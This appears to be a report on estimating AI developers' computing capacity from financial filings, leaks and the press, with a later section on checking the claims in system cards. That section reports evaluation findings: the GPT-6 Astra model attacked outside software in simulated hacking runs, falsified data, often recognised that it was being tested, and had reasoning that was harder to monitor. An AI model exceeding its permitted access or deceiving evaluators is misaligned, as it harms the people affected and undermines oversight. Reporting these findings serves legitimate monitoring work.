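A second phase of 110,000 Blackwells was running by April 2026. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt as of 31 March 2026 but gave no figure for December 2025. Satellite evidence suggested that only the first phase was running in January, so Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that any of the second phase had started by the end of 2025.

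SpaceX's figure of one gigawatt is a rough check on the chip counts. The 450,000 chips in all these phases would need about 0.83 gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's figures for power per chip. SpaceX's figure may include some cooling or spare capacity, but the two numbers are close enough to make the counts believable.

SpaceX's accounts help to estimate how many chips its AI division rented from others. Depreciation on SpaceX's own AI chips rose by $1.67 billion in 2025. Separate lines for "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.85 billion, and these must include any cloud rent as well as the cost of networks and buildings. After adding a rough figure for 2024, Epoch AI concludes that SpaceX probably spent $1 billion to $2 billion a year on rented capacity and is unlikely to have spent more than $3 billion. At $2 an hour for each H100 equivalent, $1 billion to $2 billion would rent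 57,000 to 114,000 of them for a year.

The total is 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. Epoch AI's launch post gave 615,000, which is about what the model produces if none of the second phase was running.

Epoch AI assumes that SpaceX's AI division used all of Colossus until May 2026, when SpaceX began renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 1.1 million remained for its AI division. SpaceX now has other tenants too, so its total capacity is no longer a good measure of how much its AI division uses.

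### What kind of disclosure helps most

The table compares the five intervals. The ratio of each interval's top to its bottom measures how uncertain the estimate is, regardless of the developer's size.

| Developer | Middle estimate, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Top ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 1.3 | Chip counts, capacity and depreciation from the company |
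| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.7 | The company's own chart of its power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.0 | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 | Google Cloud's share and a mixed expense line |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.7 | Analysts' guesses about recommendation systems |

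Alphabet and Meta have published audited accounts for years, yet their laboratories have the widest intervals in the table because the accounts don't separate the chips used for AI research from the rest. OpenAI files nothing, but one chart in gigawatts makes its computing capacity easier to estimate than theirs. A monitor who could ask a developer for only one number should ask for the IT power available to the developer on a particular date.

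The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that an outsider can't tell which had more capacity. Epoch AI is more confident that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, and thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

All these estimates are a year old, and the developers have grown quickly since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips provide more computing per dollar, so OpenAI's capacity could have more than tripled, to over 5 million H100e. Anthropic's quarterly bills imply that it spent nearly $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026, over two and a half times as much as in all of 2025.

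### Dividing capacity between research and customers

A promise to limit training applies only to the capacity a developer uses for research and training, not to the capacity it uses to serve customers.

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half its computing for research in 2025 and a larger share in 2024. Half of the $16.3 billion bill puts research spending at about $8 billion. If research chips cost as much to rent as the others, OpenAI had nearly 900,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025.

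OpenAI uses only some of that research capacity to train the models it releases. Epoch AI found earlier that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer could therefore cancel a large training run, use the chips for experiments instead, and still spend almost the same amount on research.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on press reports in December 2025 that put the cost of training that year at $4.1 billion and the gross margin at 40%. On revenue of $4.5 billion, a 40% margin implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Training would then account for about 60% of computing costs.

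The prospectus gives firmer totals but doesn't break them down by use. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how it divides that resource. Tom's Hardware compared the total computing bill with the cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. On that basis, serving those customers took at most 44% of the bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Free access to Claude took up to another 7% in the 2026 period, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

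In dollars, that last category roughly quintupled in a year, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. A monitor can't tell how much of the growth came from training, because the category also includes employees' use of Claude to write code.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, disclosed more detail in their prospectuses, which give separate figures for research computing and for computing used to serve customers. Epoch AI converted these figures to dollars.

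| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use | At most $2.4 billion, plus free access | At least 66% | Calculated from the prospectus |
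| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Prospectus |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Prospectus |

Z.ai has by far the highest research share, but it doesn't train models on a large scale. At an assumed $2 per H100e-hour, its research bill would have paid for about 21,000 H100e, a small fraction of OpenAI's capacity. Its share is high partly because it had few customers to serve, with revenue of only $27 million in those six months.

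## Learning about a private developer from other companies and the press

OpenAI publishes no accounts, and Anthropic published none until October 2026. But both developers buy computing capacity from listed companies and have listed companies as shareholders, and those companies report to their own investors. capefearadvisors counted 999 EDGAR filings from 1 January to 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, none of them written by Anthropic.

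Most of the 999 came from investment funds, which have to list what they own. Someone monitoring chips and data centres needs the much smaller number from Anthropic's counterparties, the companies it has contracts with.

### How to search

A monitor can work through the record in five steps:

1. List the developer's suppliers, customers, lenders and shareholders. The developer's own press releases are a good start, and the list should include landlords and power companies as well as cloud providers.
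2. Search the full text of EDGAR for the developer's name, then for the names of its subsidiaries and data centres.
3. If a counterparty's filings don't name the developer, read its notes on large customers, guarantees and commitments. Then compare the amounts and dates with press releases.
4. Read any letters between the SEC's staff and the counterparty.
5. For each contract, record the amount, the term, who can cancel it and the date of the document.

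The third step often works because companies are more willing to name their customers in press releases than in filings. Broadcom told the SEC that it was guaranteeing debt for "a customer", but its press release on the same deal named Anthropic. In April 2026, CoreWeave announced a multi-year contract with Anthropic, and the press valued the deal at $6.8 billion. Three months later, capefearadvisors found no mention of Anthropic in any of CoreWeave's filings for the year, so a monitor who searched only EDGAR would have missed the deal.

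The wording of a filing is sometimes a good clue to the identity of an unnamed company. Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company," and OpenAI describes itself in those words. CoreWeave's largest customers are harder to identify from its reports, which give their shares of revenue but don't describe them.

### What suppliers disclose

SpaceX gave the clearest account of a computing contract in its May 2026 prospectus, in a passage that Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced on his blog. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. The payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

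In the same passage, SpaceX mentioned it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. Companies rarely link a named model to a named site in a filing, and a monitor who searched only for the contract could easily miss this detail.

On 29 May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract as an exhibit, and their letter became public on 13 July, according to capefearadvisors.

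Anthropic's two largest cloud contracts, with Google and Amazon, were much harder to find. Google includes its contract in a backlog of cloud orders worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Amazon refers to an "amended commercial arrangement" without giving an amount. TeraWulf, a small data-centre company, disclosed far more in an 8-K filed in July 2026. It is leasing Anthropic roughly 401 megawatts of capacity in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years, and will deliver it in late 2027 and early 2028.

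This pattern follows from the materiality test. A 401-megawatt lease can transform TeraWulf's business, while a much larger contract may barely change an investor's view of Alphabet. A monitor will therefore learn most from a developer's smaller suppliers, even though larger ones provide most of its capacity.

Customers' filings are less useful, since few companies spend enough on an AI model for the cost to matter to their shareholders. When a company mentions a developer, the reason may have nothing to do with computing. For example, News Corp named Anthropic in a quarterly report because its publisher HarperCollins expects money from a legal settlement.

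### What shareholders and lenders disclose

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can convert into shares. It also recorded a $12.3 billion gain on shares in private companies, mainly because its Anthropic stock had risen in value.

When Anthropic's valuation rises, investors record a gain on their notes and Anthropic records a loss. The gain is not evidence of more computing or more sales. Observer reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $94.3 billion of it from this kind of revaluation. A monitor should ignore the net loss and look at operating costs.

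Amazon's report also contains a more promising disclosure, a credit line for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing capacity. The credit line expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which would be May 2029. If Anthropic borrows under it, a monitor can infer that Amazon has delivered some of the capacity. If Anthropic doesn't borrow, the monitor learns nothing, because Anthropic has plenty of cash and may not need the loan.

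Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is large enough that Microsoft has to include a share of OpenAI's results in its own. It reported that OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Dividing that by the 27% stake Microsoft announced in October implies that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion that quarter, or $9.5 billion using the 32.5% stake Microsoft held before OpenAI's reorganisation. Both estimates are probably too low, because the $3.1 billion was after tax.

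The same line can also mislead. Although OpenAI was still losing money, Microsoft reported a $7.6 billion gain from it in the following quarter, because the reorganisation had changed the value of Microsoft's stake on paper.

Guarantees can reveal how much equipment a developer has leased. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), banks and Blackstone are lending to a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will make up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. Broadcom's greatest possible loss, with the equipment worth nothing, is about $43 billion:

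$43 billion ÷ 0.725 ≈ $59 billion outstanding

The result is close to the size of the whole deal. If Broadcom updates its maximum loss each quarter, a monitor could repeat the calculation to see roughly how much debt remains. That maximum will fall as Anthropic pays rent, so a decline wouldn't mean the chips were gone.

### Leaks and testimony

The best leak so far is OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. The writer Ed Zitron published figures from the accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion. It lost $20.92 billion on its operations, and its net loss came to $60.4 billion. About 81% of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft. About 9% of revenue came from two of OpenAI's investors, SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million).

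Anthropic's prospectus makes these accounts more believable. OpenAI had $2.60 of operating costs for each dollar of revenue in 2025. Reuters reports that Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion, or about $2.75 per dollar. One might expect two companies in the same business with similar computing bills to have similar ratios of costs to revenue.

Leaks about single contracts can be accurate as well. On 26 August 2026, a person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic would pay Nscale, a British cloud provider, $45 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. Two months later, Anthropic's prospectus gave the contract's value as up to about $44.6 billion. The leak also included the location, West Virginia, and the power, about 460 megawatts. It is still useful now that the official figure is public, because the prospectus gives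 no capacity in gigawatts.

For a press estimate of Anthropic's total capacity in *Future in motion*, Muppidi and Huang spoke to 14 people with knowledge of the company, its investors and the industry. They report that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. A monitor should record these figures as targets until a supplier or a satellite image confirms them.

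Some reports have only one source. The Financial Times wrote in November that Anthropic had agreed to commit $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators. Observer notes that Reuters repeated the story but couldn't verify it. A report isn't more reliable because several outlets carry it if they all got it from the Financial Times.

Greg Brockman forecast in court testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Testimony deserves more trust than an anonymous remark because a witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution. But this was a forecast, and OpenAI could spend less even if Brockman testified honestly.

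Outlets can also introduce errors when they republish each other's reports. Reuters wrote in a September report, carried by Business Standard, that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing and other infrastructure "in coming years". The Korea Times' version, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), has "in coming year", and its summary puts the spending in the next year. Dropping the "s" made a ten-year plan look like a one-year plan. Checking the figure against Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing would have caught the error, because $518 billion is about 70 times that amount.

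### How close were the estimates for 2025?

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to test the press figures that Epoch AI and other outsiders had been using.

| Anthropic in 2025 | Press-based estimate | Prospectus | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | Nearly $4.6 billion | About −2% |
| Computing | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | −7% |
| Computing minus revenue | $2.3 billion | About $2.7 billion | −16% |

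The revenue error could be mostly rounding. The computing error is larger, but it has at least two innocent explanations. Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" line may include items that a report on chips and cloud services leaves out. The press figures also appeared in December 2025, so they had to include a forecast for the last few weeks of the year. The missing $530 million is about two weeks of spending at the rate of the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent about $3.35 billion on computing.

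The last row of the table shows how small errors can grow when an analyst combines estimates. Neither press figure was off by more than 8%, but the difference between them was off by twice that.

Zitron's earlier reporting passes a similar test. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* (2025) quotes his figure of $2.55 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic has since reported $1.16 billion for the first half of that year. Its revenue of about $16.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly 12 times that of a year earlier, which implies $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and brings the nine-month total to just under $2.6 billion. Zitron also reported that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion with Amazon in those nine months. The accounts of the prospectus in Tom's Hardware and elsewhere don't break down past spending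 by supplier, so that figure remains unconfirmed.

The reported gross margin of 40% for 2025 is also plausible. It implies that serving customers cost about $2.8 billion. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic spent $1.02 billion of that in the first half of the year, when its margin was only 12%, so the second-half margin would have to be about 49%. That increase is believable because the margin reached 85% in the first half of 2026.

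Some analysts refuse to use press reports. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, by AllMind, a company that sells AI software, treats any number found only in the press as unknown. This protects readers from rumours, but it would have given them a less accurate picture of Anthropic, because the main revenue figure the company had published for the end of 2025 was a "run-rate" of about $9 billion, nearly twice its actual revenue that year.

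A run-rate estimates annual revenue by assuming that recent sales will continue for a year. According to National Law Review, Anthropic's prospectus multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12. For a company whose revenue is growing twelvefold in a year, the result is bound to be far above actual annual revenue. The $9 billion was accurate as a run-rate, but not as a measure of the year's revenue. The press estimate of $4.5 billion, which came from unnamed people, was much closer to what a monitor needed.

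This comparison covers only one developer in one year. The results suggest that well-sourced press figures for a large developer's past spending can be accurate to within about 10%, but they don't show that the same is true of OpenAI or of smaller companies that fewer reporters follow.

### Revenue and computing costs in 2026

The prospectus also gives unaudited figures for 2026. The table combines numbers from Tom's Hardware, UA.News and Observer. The first- and third-quarter figures are each the difference between two published totals.

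| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Computing as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 159% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 71% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

A monitor who estimated Anthropic's computing from its revenue would have been badly wrong. Revenue rose about two and a half times between the first and second quarters, while spending on computing rose by about two thirds. Anthropic explains that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so sales can jump without any new chips. In the third quarter, spending on computing rose relative to revenue because the company bought extra short-term capacity.

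OpenAI's revenue figures leak more often than its computing costs, so there is reason to be careful about inferring its computing from its revenue. A report that its sales had doubled would provide little information about its chips.

### What outsiders knew about the contracts

Outsiders had much worse information about Anthropic's future commitments than about its past spending. The table compares what they knew about five suppliers before September 2026 with the disclosures in two versions of the prospectus.

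| Supplier | Known before September 2026 | Draft seen by Reuters, 29 September | Public S-1, 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Near $100 billion, from the press | $110 billion | At least $110 billion |
| Nscale | $45 billion, from the press | Not in Reuters' list | Up to $44.6 billion |
| SpaceX | $45 billion, from SpaceX's prospectus | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Google | "Tens of billions", from the press | $111.1 billion | At least $114.5 billion |
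| Broadcom | About $35 billion of debt | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion |

SpaceX's prospectus was the only official document that gave a full price. It was accurate in May, but by October it was the most outdated source, because SpaceX and Anthropic had since signed further agreements that raised the payments from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

The next check should be easier because both companies now report to the SEC. If SpaceX delivers the full capacity in December 2026 as planned, Anthropic will owe it about $9.3 billion a quarter. An amount that large should appear in both companies' accounts. If it doesn't, the first explanations to check would be a late delivery or a cancellation.

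The Broadcom figure was too low for a different reason. The $35 billion was the first round of borrowing for one vehicle, while the $161.2 billion is the rent Anthropic expects to pay on all its Broadcom leases. An outsider who added up the known debt would have found less than a quarter of the total.

### The competing totals

Several totals for Anthropic's commitments appeared in 2026, and each answers a slightly different question.

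| Date in 2026 | Total | Who published it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-year | About $145 billion | InterCapital | Three announced agreements |
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Reuters | Six suppliers in a confidential draft |
| 26 October | About $637 billion | Kahawatungu | Seven suppliers in the public S-1 |
| 26 October | $782 billion to $807 billion | Tom's Hardware | The same seven, plus AMD and future TPU deliveries |
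| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic | All purchase commitments and leases with fixed amounts |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Anthropic | The same, updated |

The lowest total comes from InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* (2026), which covered Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, SpaceX, and Google and Broadcom. SpaceX's $45 billion and the reported $100 billion for Amazon already add up to $145 billion, so the total seems to include nothing for 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs, because no one had published a price.

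The amounts in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* add up to Reuters' $518 billion. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for $413.7 billion, SpaceX for $84.5 billion and AMD for $20 billion. The first four make up 80% of the total, which matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) left out AMD but included two more suppliers, Nscale and Lambda, and used the larger amounts in the public version for SpaceX, Microsoft and Google. Tom's Hardware then added AMD's $20 billion and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs arriving between 2028 and 2031. MarketWatch's widely quoted "up to $807 billion" matches the top of that range.

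Anthropic's own total covers different commitments from the $807 billion. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total leaves out the future TPUs. At the amounts in the November version, the seven suppliers named above account for at most about $644 billion of Anthropic's total, so at least $250 billion must belong to contracts that the press totals missed.

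Some of the $250 billion is probably the $125.2 billion lease for Anthropic's new data-centre programme, and some may be long leases like TeraWulf's. Muppidi and Huang write that Anthropic signed dozens of contracts, including with data-centre start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners. Any listed companies among them may have described their part of the $250 billion in their own filings, so a monitor who wants to find the buildings should search those filings.

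The $895.4 billion also includes about $213.8 billion (24%) that Anthropic may never owe, because the contracts depend on conditions such as financing and permits or can be ended. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time. Muppidi and Huang describe the full $895.4 billion as commitments that Anthropic largely can't back out of, but that is true of only about $682 billion.

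But the total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without a fixed price. Of these, Infobae mentions only the TPUs, at $125 billion to $150 billion, leaving a gap of $25 billion. AMD's contract, which has no fixed price and should exceed $20 billion, probably explains most of that gap.

The evidence strongly suggests that the total was missing from the October version because the table was unfinished. The whole table had been blank since the first draft, and Anthropic filled it in a week later. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) was therefore probably wrong to call the total "redacted", which would mean that Anthropic had decided to keep it secret.

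Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. Both figures use the same definition, so they show how fast the commitments grew, which none of the earlier totals does.

UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) dates $417 billion of agreements to 31 December 2025, but that total is probably from a later date. Equipment leases could explain part of the gap between it and the $55 billion above. But Anthropic's large contracts with Google and Amazon run from April and May 2026, and it signed the SpaceX agreements between May and October.

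The only recent total for OpenAI's spending commitments is the Wall Street Journal's figure of around $750 billion by the end of the decade. That is about two thirds more than the $451.6 billion Anthropic has committed to spend before the end of 2030, provided that the Journal's sources left out the same kinds of optional and unpriced deals as Anthropic did. Anthropic's full total of $900.9 billion is not directly comparable because it runs to 2045.

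## Reading model documentation and incident reports

A monitor can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending to estimate how much computing capacity they have, but not to judge what their models can do. The main public evidence of a model's capabilities is its system card, which the developer usually publishes when it releases the model. The card covers test results, safeguards, and the company's judgment on whether the model crossed any of its danger thresholds. It sometimes includes results from outside testers.

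Nobody audits system cards, and the company chooses most of the tests, sets most of the pass marks and decides what to leave out. Readers therefore have to work out who vouches for each claim.

### Who can check the claims about GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The table lists some of the main claims in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Critical" and "High" are danger levels in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

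| Claim | Main evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a medical test | A public set of questions | Outsiders |
| It resists malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages better than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | Internal tests, and attacks by the security company Gray Swan | Checked by a named third party |
| Its written reasoning is harder to monitor | Internal tests, and some by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Partly checked by a named third party |
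| It reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity | Attacks on an unnamed browser and operating system, and tests by the security company Irregular | Mostly the company's word |
| It reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, but not Critical | Internal tests, and some by the non-profit SecureBio | Test results partly checked, but the judgment is the company's |
| It misbehaves seriously about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated tasks based on OpenAI employees' work | The company's word |
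| It doesn't reach the High level in AI self-improvement | Mostly internal tests | The company's word |
| OpenAI encrypts Astra's weights and monitors all its internal tool use | A description of the safeguards | The company's word |

Outsiders can check the HealthBench score because they can use both the test and the model. OpenAI takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters by which the average answer exceeds 2,000. Astra's raw score was 68.2, and its answers averaged 3,185 characters:

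68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 ≈ 64.7

The result matches the published score, which confirms only the arithmetic. OpenAI corrected its HealthBench figures on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original test. An outsider would have to run the questions through Astra again to confirm the raw score.

A claim can be hard to check even when the test is public. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Anyone who repeated the test on the ordinary version of Astra would probably run into its cyber safeguards. OpenAI also warns that Astra may have learned about some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory.

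The Critical rating rests on firmer evidence, but outsiders can't see most of it. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser to attack without hints. Astra broke in after 29 hours, but that copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. The experts then asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the browser's name because the flaws might still be unpatched. It has reported them to the browser's makers, so a monitor may be able to confirm part of this account later from their security bulletins.

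Irregular's results support the claim that Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't establish that Astra is Critical. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category.

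### What a named tester adds

Outside tests are most useful when they give a different picture from the company's own. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting target that it wasn't supposed to attack, and Astra never attacked it. UK AISI ran a different simulation, in which Astra faced a hard hacking problem and seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

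All of this took place in a simulation, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be fake. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly recognises as simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one experiment, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned that it was being tested in 41% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, which a reader who saw only the 17 in 10,000 figure would miss.

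The claim that Astra misbehaves half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol rests on a comparison that outsiders cannot rerun, because the tasks are confidential. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions, had each model continue them, and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. Astra got 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol got 73. With so few flags, a modest change in how the monitor judges borderline cases could change the ratio.

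The self-improvement rating is also hard to check, although it matters a great deal to anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research (78.05%), and OpenAI judged this to be below the High level. The bugs are private, and OpenAI names no outside tester in its section on self-improvement.

### Thresholds and cards that change

A statement that a model is "below the threshold" can be compared with an earlier one only if the threshold has stayed the same. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi found that Anthropic had changed its test for new biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that could significantly help attackers, while the new wording covers only those that could stand in for scarce, world-class human experts. Anthropic called this a clarification in the system card but a revision in the safety policy. Because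 thezvi reads the new threshold as strictly harder to reach, a monitor should compare the two versions of the policy before concluding that a newer model is no more dangerous.

Some cards also have to be read alongside others. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bases part of its risk judgment on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed in an earlier card. Model names can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, so a monitor who counted names would count one model twice.

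Cards can change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9 September to explain the limits of its alignment tests, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. It made further changes on 22 and 29 September. It's worth saving a dated copy, as with a prospectus.

### What the cards leave out

The Astra card's section on data and training is only a few paragraphs long. In it, OpenAI says it trained the model on "diverse datasets", filtered the data and used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. OpenAI doesn't disclose the amount of computing, the size of the datasets, the type or number of chips, or how many training runs it started and abandoned. A monitor therefore can't use the card to test the earlier sections' estimates of OpenAI's research capacity.

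Readers can still find some clues about timing. One of OpenAI's hacking tests uses only flaws that became public between June and August 2026, which OpenAI says was after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The data that gave Astra its general knowledge must therefore mostly predate June, although other stages of training could have continued later.

The card also shows that OpenAI has versions of the model that the public can't use. For some biology tests, the company used a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI employees were also using Astra before its release. But companies normally publish a card when they release a model, so if a developer trained a powerful model and used it only for its own research, outsiders might find no sign of it in system cards.

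### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

These gaps are common across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. It was published in December 2025 and is the latest edition. A company gets one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover what went into the model (34), the model itself and its release (30), and how people use it (36).

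The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, and these responses raised the average score by almost 10 points. The scores therefore partly measure how much effort a company put into responding to the index.

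The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The table shows the scores of some well-known developers and how many of the nine computing indicators each satisfied.

| Developer | 2024 score | 2025 score | Computing indicators satisfied in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 0 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | 4 |
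| Meta | 60 | 31 | 2 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 1 |

The 17-point fall exaggerates the decline. The four companies that joined the index in 2025 scored only 14 to 32. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The other 11 points come from changes in which companies took part.

Even the six-point drop is hard to interpret, because Wan and colleagues made the index stricter. They kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged and added 55 completely new ones, so a company could disclose the same facts in both years and lose points.

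The specific things that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a real decline in transparency. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ operations, but gave no such figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

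For monitoring frontier AI, the computing scores matter more than the averages. The developers whose models probably used the most computing disclosed the least about it. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing they used for their final training run, and their models are small by frontier standards. IBM put the cost of one model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million.

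A point doesn't always mean that the company disclosed the information. Wan and colleagues often give a point to a company that explains it doesn't have the information and names the supplier that does. A monitor who wants actual numbers should read the companies' reports rather than rely on the scores.

The index team also tested whether an AI agent could help search for disclosures. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company, but on eight it missed information that people had found. It did worst on data and computing, where the answer is often deep inside a long technical document. It also returned irrelevant material, so an expert still had to check everything it found.

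### What the law makes public

Since the index came out, more of this documentation has become compulsory. The three laws that now matter most all let companies withhold some details, such as trade secrets.

| Law | What the developer must publish | What it sends only to authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents |
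| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Documents similar to California's | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, including training computation, and reports of serious incidents |

SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its strictest rules apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. When these large developers release a frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. They can do this in a system card. The law doesn't require them to publish how much computing they used to train the model.

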